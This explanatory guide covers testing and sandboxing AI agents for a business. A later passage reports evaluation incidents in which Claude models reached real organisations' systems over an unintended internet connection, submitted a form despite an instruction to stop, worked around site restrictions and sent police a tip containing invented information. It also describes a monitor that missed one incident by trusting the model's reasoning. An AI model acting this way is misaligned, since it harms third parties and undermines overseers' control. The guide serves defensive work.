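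In their tests, restoring a snapshot took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. A firm can use this to decide which packages to include in the snapshot. If a package takes up 200 megabytes and needs 5 seconds to load from disk, including it adds 0.62 seconds to every start and saves 5 seconds whenever a program uses it. Including it therefore saves time on average if more than about 12% of programs use it (0.62 ÷ 5).

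Startup time matters most for short tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a startup time of under 200 milliseconds for one hosted microVM service. If a script runs for 50 milliseconds, waiting 200 milliseconds for a new microVM makes the whole job take five times as long. *Sandlock* is therefore designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. But either delay adds little to the running time of an agent that waits several seconds for each model reply. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also suggests keeping a pool of sandboxes ready, which shortens the wait but uses memory while they are idle.

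Sandboxing can also make an agent less useful, which can be a larger drawback. The claude.ai container limits damage the most because it can't open the user's files or keep a project between sessions, but many people want an agent that can do both. Local sandboxes allow more but take work to set up. Anthropic describes its own as safe but hard to maintain because each new capability has to be configured.

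Some developers decide that sandboxing isn't worth the trouble. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, and only 26 of them (38.2%) were using a sandbox. Another 35 had never used one, and most of those had never considered it. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 with having to set everything up again and 7 with sharing files. The survey was informal and drew on his own contacts, a third of whom worked in security, so the share using sandboxes may well be lower among ordinary developers.

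Prasakis designed SideKernel to address these complaints, and it offers less protection as a result. It automatically shares the current folder, with permission to change or delete anything in it, and leaves the network open until the user switches it off. Its default settings therefore don't meet NVIDIA's first mandatory control. A developer who would otherwise run the agent without a sandbox is still better off using SideKernel.

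Isolation also hides the agent from the firm's own security team. Many companies install software on every computer to detect suspicious activity, but it can't monitor what happens inside a virtual machine, so Claude Cowork appears as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of what happened inside, but concedes that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. A firm whose rules require live monitoring may have to accept the weaker boundary of an operating-system sandbox, where the agent's programs should remain visible because they run on the host.

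## Testing the boundaries before release and after every change

The retailer's refund assistant now depends partly on system prompt instructions, which the model follows most of the time, and partly on outside controls, which should work every time. The retailer needs many trials to estimate how often the model breaks a prompt rule, but a few well-chosen attempts can usually show whether an outside control is switched on and covers what it should.

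### Measuring a prompt rule

Suppose the system prompt tells the assistant never to promise a refund before the payment service has confirmed it. The retailer could test the rule like this:

1. Collect real messages about refunds and remove the personal data. Before launch, old emails to the help desk will do.
2. Separate the ordinary messages from the contradicting ones, in which the customer presses for a promise. If there are too few contradicting messages, write more, but report their results separately.
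3. Add conditions the live system will meet, such as long conversations and text written by sellers.
4. Set some of the messages aside, so that nobody can tune the prompt to them.
5. Run every message several times through the complete application, with the model version and reasoning setting that customers will get.
6. Report the failures on ordinary and contradicting messages separately, with a range of uncertainty.

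The ordinary messages also reveal needless refusals. Wording that stops the assistant from making promises might also stop it from telling customers about refunds that have already gone through.

If 12 of 400 trials fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 5.2% (by Wilson's formula, a standard choice for proportions). That interval is too narrow if the 400 trials are 80 messages repeated five times each, because failures tend to cluster on particular messages. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same message. With five repeats and a ρ of 0.5, the 400 trials are equivalent to about 133 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 1.2% and 7.5%. For a given budget, testing new messages is therefore usually more useful than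 adding repeats, although the retailer needs some repeats to measure how strongly the failures cluster.

### The rule of three

If no trial fails, the best estimate is 0%, which nobody should take literally. With a true failure rate of p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This is the rule of three. After n clean trials, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean trials support a claim of under 3%, and a claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000. If some trials fail, the same claim needs more:

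| Failures | Trials needed to claim a rate under 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

The team has to fix the number of trials in advance, because the confidence figure no longer applies if the team keeps testing until the results look good. The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 clean trials are 300 messages run ten times each, and each message either always fails or never does, the repeats add nothing, and the retailer can claim only that fewer than 1% of such messages fail.

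The bound applies only to messages like those in the test, not to an attacker who revises the wording after each refusal, as in the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.7. For a rule that someone might profit from breaking, the retailer should pay people to try to break it, give them a fixed number of attempts and report how often they succeed. The result still depends on how skilled those people are.

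After a change to the prompt or model, the team can run the same messages again, but small differences in the failure rate are hard to detect. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the team needs about 1,140 independent trials of each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Testing many rules at once also produces false alarms, on average one for every 20 unchanged rules at the usual 5% threshold. Before rewriting a rule that the model seems to follow less often, the team can retest it on new messages.

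### Testing a control without the model

Testers should check the £50 refund limit with the cases where a programmer is most likely to have made a mistake, such as a refund of exactly £50, a penny more, or a second refund on the same order. Thousands of random requests would be wasteful, because a program that compares two numbers always gives the same answer for the same numbers.

These tests should leave the model out. If a tester asks the assistant for £600 and gets nothing, the payment service may have blocked the refund, or the model may never have requested it. In the latter case the tester has learned nothing about the payment service. A script that uses the assistant's own account can send the request directly. The retailer's script might make these attempts, with the refunds going to a test copy of the payment service:

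| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Refund £35 on the £35 kettle | Paid |
| Refund £50.01 on the £600 television | Held for a manager |
| Refund £30 twice on another television, at the same moment | One paid, one held |
| Look up another customer's order | Empty result |
| Read a dummy password file outside the chart tool's folder | Refused |
| Connect from the chart tool's sandbox to a test server that isn't on its list | Refused |
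| Connect from the same sandbox to an address on its list | Connected |

The permitted attempts matter as much as the forbidden ones, because if the script's network is down, every forbidden connection will fail and the egress control will appear to work. The simultaneous refunds test for a common programming error, in which the payment service reads the total refunded so far for both requests before it records either payment, and so pays both. The dummy file and the test server belong to the retailer, so nothing leaks if a control fails.

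The tester should also check that each refused attempt was logged with the time, the account and the rule that applied. If a control blocks an attack without recording it, the attacker can keep looking for a gap unnoticed.

The tester should also note what enforces each limit, because that determines how long a passed test remains good evidence. A file that nobody copied into the sandbox will stay unreadable until someone copies it there. A limit enforced by the operating system's kernel or a hypervisor is hard for the agent to undo, but an administrator can still misconfigure it. A check in the agent's own software is weaker, because it fails if the agent finds a way around it. A limit stated only in the prompt isn't an outside control, and the retailer should measure it as a prompt rule.

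### Policies that fail silently

Many controls read their rules from a policy file, often in JSON. A missing comma can make the whole file unreadable, and the program may not recognise a misspelled setting. Some programs ignore such errors and run without the affected rules, and the administrator sees no difference.

In September 2026 GitHub released a validator for the settings that companies use to manage its coding assistant, Copilot. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a blog post by a consultancy, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A validator of this kind finds errors in how the settings are written, but it can't detect that an administrator has allowed access to the wrong folder or that one developer's laptop never received the new file.

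Convective therefore recommends starting a new agent session after each policy change and checking which rules it loaded. Testers should then attempt the forbidden actions with a script that reruns after every change, because an update to the tool can stop a rule from applying. Convective sells this kind of work, but a firm can try the advice in an afternoon.

A tool may also be unable to apply a rule, for example because the operating system lacks a feature it needs. Some tools then run the agent without a sandbox. According to Convective, Copilot's local sandbox stops with an error instead, which is what a firm should want. The tester can check which happens by disabling the feature on a spare machine. The local sandbox doesn't cover Copilot's cloud sessions or remote machines, so a test on a laptop doesn't show how those behave.

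Default settings cause similar gaps. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators turn the cloud agent's firewall on or off across a whole organisation. Unless they use it, each repository (a project's store of code) has its own firewall setting, so the firewall may be on in the repository the tester chose and off in another. Defaults can also change what a feature does without anyone editing its setting. Convective reports that from 22 October 2026, any Copilot feature a company had left unconfigured began to follow the company's global default.

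### A test environment that was open to the internet

A simple connection test would have exposed a fault that Anthropic overlooked for months. The company measures how well its models can carry out cyberattacks by giving them a fictional target and a piece of hidden text to steal from it. The models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The test environments were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built them.

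Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six of them. In each incident, Claude got into the real systems of an organisation unrelated to the exercise. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

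Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who watched 3,000 runs would have had about a 12% chance of seeing one. The true chance depended on which runs the tester watched, because all the incidents came from one partner's environments. Trying to open a web page from inside those environments once would have revealed the fault. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests could have prevented the incidents.

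The prompt may have made matters worse. A model that has been told it has no internet access has reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the sandbox turns out to be open, the claim is false but the instruction still applies. For the same reason, the retailer's system prompt should say "Do not look up other customers' orders" instead of "You can only see this customer's orders", which would mislead the model if someone misconfigured the database.

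Better wording might not have been enough, though. In July, Anthropic blamed the attacks mainly on the models' false belief that the targets were simulated. By September, it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and thought it had trusted the models' own accounts too much. When the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still believes closed environments would have prevented the incidents.

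The September report also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The July review had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed some. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan looked for signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. If the application records every outside connection with the run that made it, an investigator can look up the connections instead of inferring them from the conversation.

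### What Anthropic changed

In August, Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants testers to confirm that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. They should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's settings and then try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. That would be excessive for a help desk but reasonable for a firm whose agents run code next to valuable data, because a model may try routes that a test script does not cover.

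Anthropic also asks testers to check that each exercise has a solution. In two of the July incidents, Claude turned to the open internet after failing to reach its intended target. Business tasks fail too, for instance when a database is offline or an order number is wrong. The retailer's test set should include such cases, and the assistant should pass only if it reports the problem or hands the customer to a person.

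Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the three July incidents. Its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. The action classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it classed the environment as simulated. Anthropic was testing its own products on cases it already knew about, but the miss is a good reason to give a monitor the record of actions and connections as well as the agent's explanation of them.

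### How far the incidents apply to a business

Anthropic's tests were very different from ordinary help desk use. The prompt told the models to attack something, the models ran without the classifiers that customers' versions have, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and its new rules for outside testers don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies that deploy agents, thinks two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

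A later report makes the difference from ordinary use look smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers tests outside cybersecurity and the company's own everyday use of Claude. It describes models that submitted a sensitive form when they shouldn't have and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the practical impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than the earlier ones.

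The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite an instruction to stop before submitting it. It also reports that another run sent a police force a tip containing invented information, which the recipient's system flagged as spam. These tasks resemble the clerical work that firms want to give to agents. If the retailer has an agent fill in suppliers' forms, the rule "stop before you submit" belongs in the browser tool, which can block the final click until a person approves it.

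Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access from its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the cut. Anthropic discontinued some public tests or moved them offline. When it tried its updated detection tools on the reported cases, they blocked all of them. This check is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block cases Anthropic hasn't yet found.

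Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic, since an offline copy of a website won't have every error message and odd form of the original. The retailer faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. It can do most of its testing on copies of its own systems, then allow a few live transactions, each with a small limit and an employee watching.

### Changes on the supplier's side

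Many suppliers let customers pin a model by requesting a specific dated version instead of a general name that may later point to a newer version. Pinning prevents some unexpected changes, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and they can change the safeguards and server software around a model without changing its weights.

Customers objected to safeguards of this kind in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had decided to limit some of the model's answers without telling the user. It soon reversed the decision in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Flagged requests would visibly switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and programs that call the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal.

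Anthropic originally planned to make the safeguard invisible, reasoning that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. An invisible one could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The argument has some force against attackers, but business customers would have suffered. If answers get worse without notice, a customer's engineers can't tell whether the cause is their prompt, the model or the supplier, and may spend days rewording a prompt that didn't cause the problem.

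The visible switch still needs testing. Suppose 2% of the retailer's requests go to the older model, which breaks a rule in 5% of its answers, compared with 1% for the newer model. The overall failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.08%, so a test of the whole service would not reveal the difference. But customers whose harmless questions trigger the switch would get rule-breaking answers five times as often as other customers. The application should record which model produced each answer, and the retailer should run its test set on both.

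To catch unannounced changes, the retailer can send a fixed set of test requests every day. It should compare daily failure counts rather than the exact answers, because the wording varies even when nothing has changed. With 100 independent requests a day and a normal failure rate of 1%, an alarm set at four or more failures would go off by chance about once every eight weeks. If the failure rate rose to 5%, the alarm would have about a 74% chance of going off on the first day.

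Teams should rerun the full test set after any change to the model version, prompt, reasoning setting or guardrail threshold, and after adding a tool or data source. The script that tests the outside controls takes minutes, so it can run after every software update.

### Logs and who holds them

A useful log records the versions of the model and system prompt, every tool call, each control's decisions, every approval and every blocked connection, but no passwords or full card numbers. Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. Anthropic could not have found its January incident in August if it had deleted its transcripts after 30 days. But keeping customers' conversations is also risky, because a thief who gets into the log can take them all. The retailer could keep the records of actions and connections for a year and delete the conversations much sooner.

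The supplier may also want to keep the conversations. Some firms have zero data retention, under which the supplier doesn't store their inputs and outputs. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for Fable 5, effective from 9 June 2026. According to its support pages, the change applied only to organisations with zero data retention, and some of those could still use Fable without the 30-day retention. Anthropic argued that it needed stored conversations to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Many regulated firms found the policy hard to accept.

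Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which conversations are stored in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

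The service entered public beta in November 2026. Help Net Security reports that each alert, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses, so a firm can send it to its usual security software without copying customers' data there. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards. OpenAI has tested a rival system with early customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes it as detecting patterns across related interactions and passing on only a narrow safety signal.

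Neither system will find the retailer's wrong refunds, because both look for misuse that concerns the supplier. The retailer still has to monitor whether its own rules are followed.

### Who reviews the alerts

In Anthropic's design, a customer can have its own staff review every alert. Many customers asked for this because regulations restrict who may read material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Their staff also know what activity is normal at the company. For example, a script that reads every employee's salary looks alarming to an outsider but may be running the monthly payroll.

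The firm then has to supply people to review alerts and to respond at any hour if an agent misbehaves. A Safety Case leaves out the conversation, so the reviewer needs permission to open the stored copy. The team that built the agent understands its behaviour best but has a reason to explain alerts away, so a separate security team should make the final decision.

Reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the alerts as false alarms and left the environments in use. A firm can have a second person recheck a sample of dismissed alerts. It can also plant a few test alerts to see whether anyone acts on them.

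### Evidence for the approver

The person who signs off the release should ask for:

- a list of the rules, with what enforces each one and what a breach could cost
- for each prompt rule, the number of different messages, repeats and failures, and the confidence interval, with ordinary and contradicting messages separate
- for any rule worth attacking, the results of people who could revise their attempts
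- the direct test results for every place the agent can run, including the permitted actions and the log entries for the refused ones
- a demonstration of what happens when the sandbox or a guardrail fails to start
- the model version, any model the supplier may substitute, and the changes that trigger a new test
- the location and retention period of the logs, the name of the person who reviews alerts, and proof that a test alert reached them
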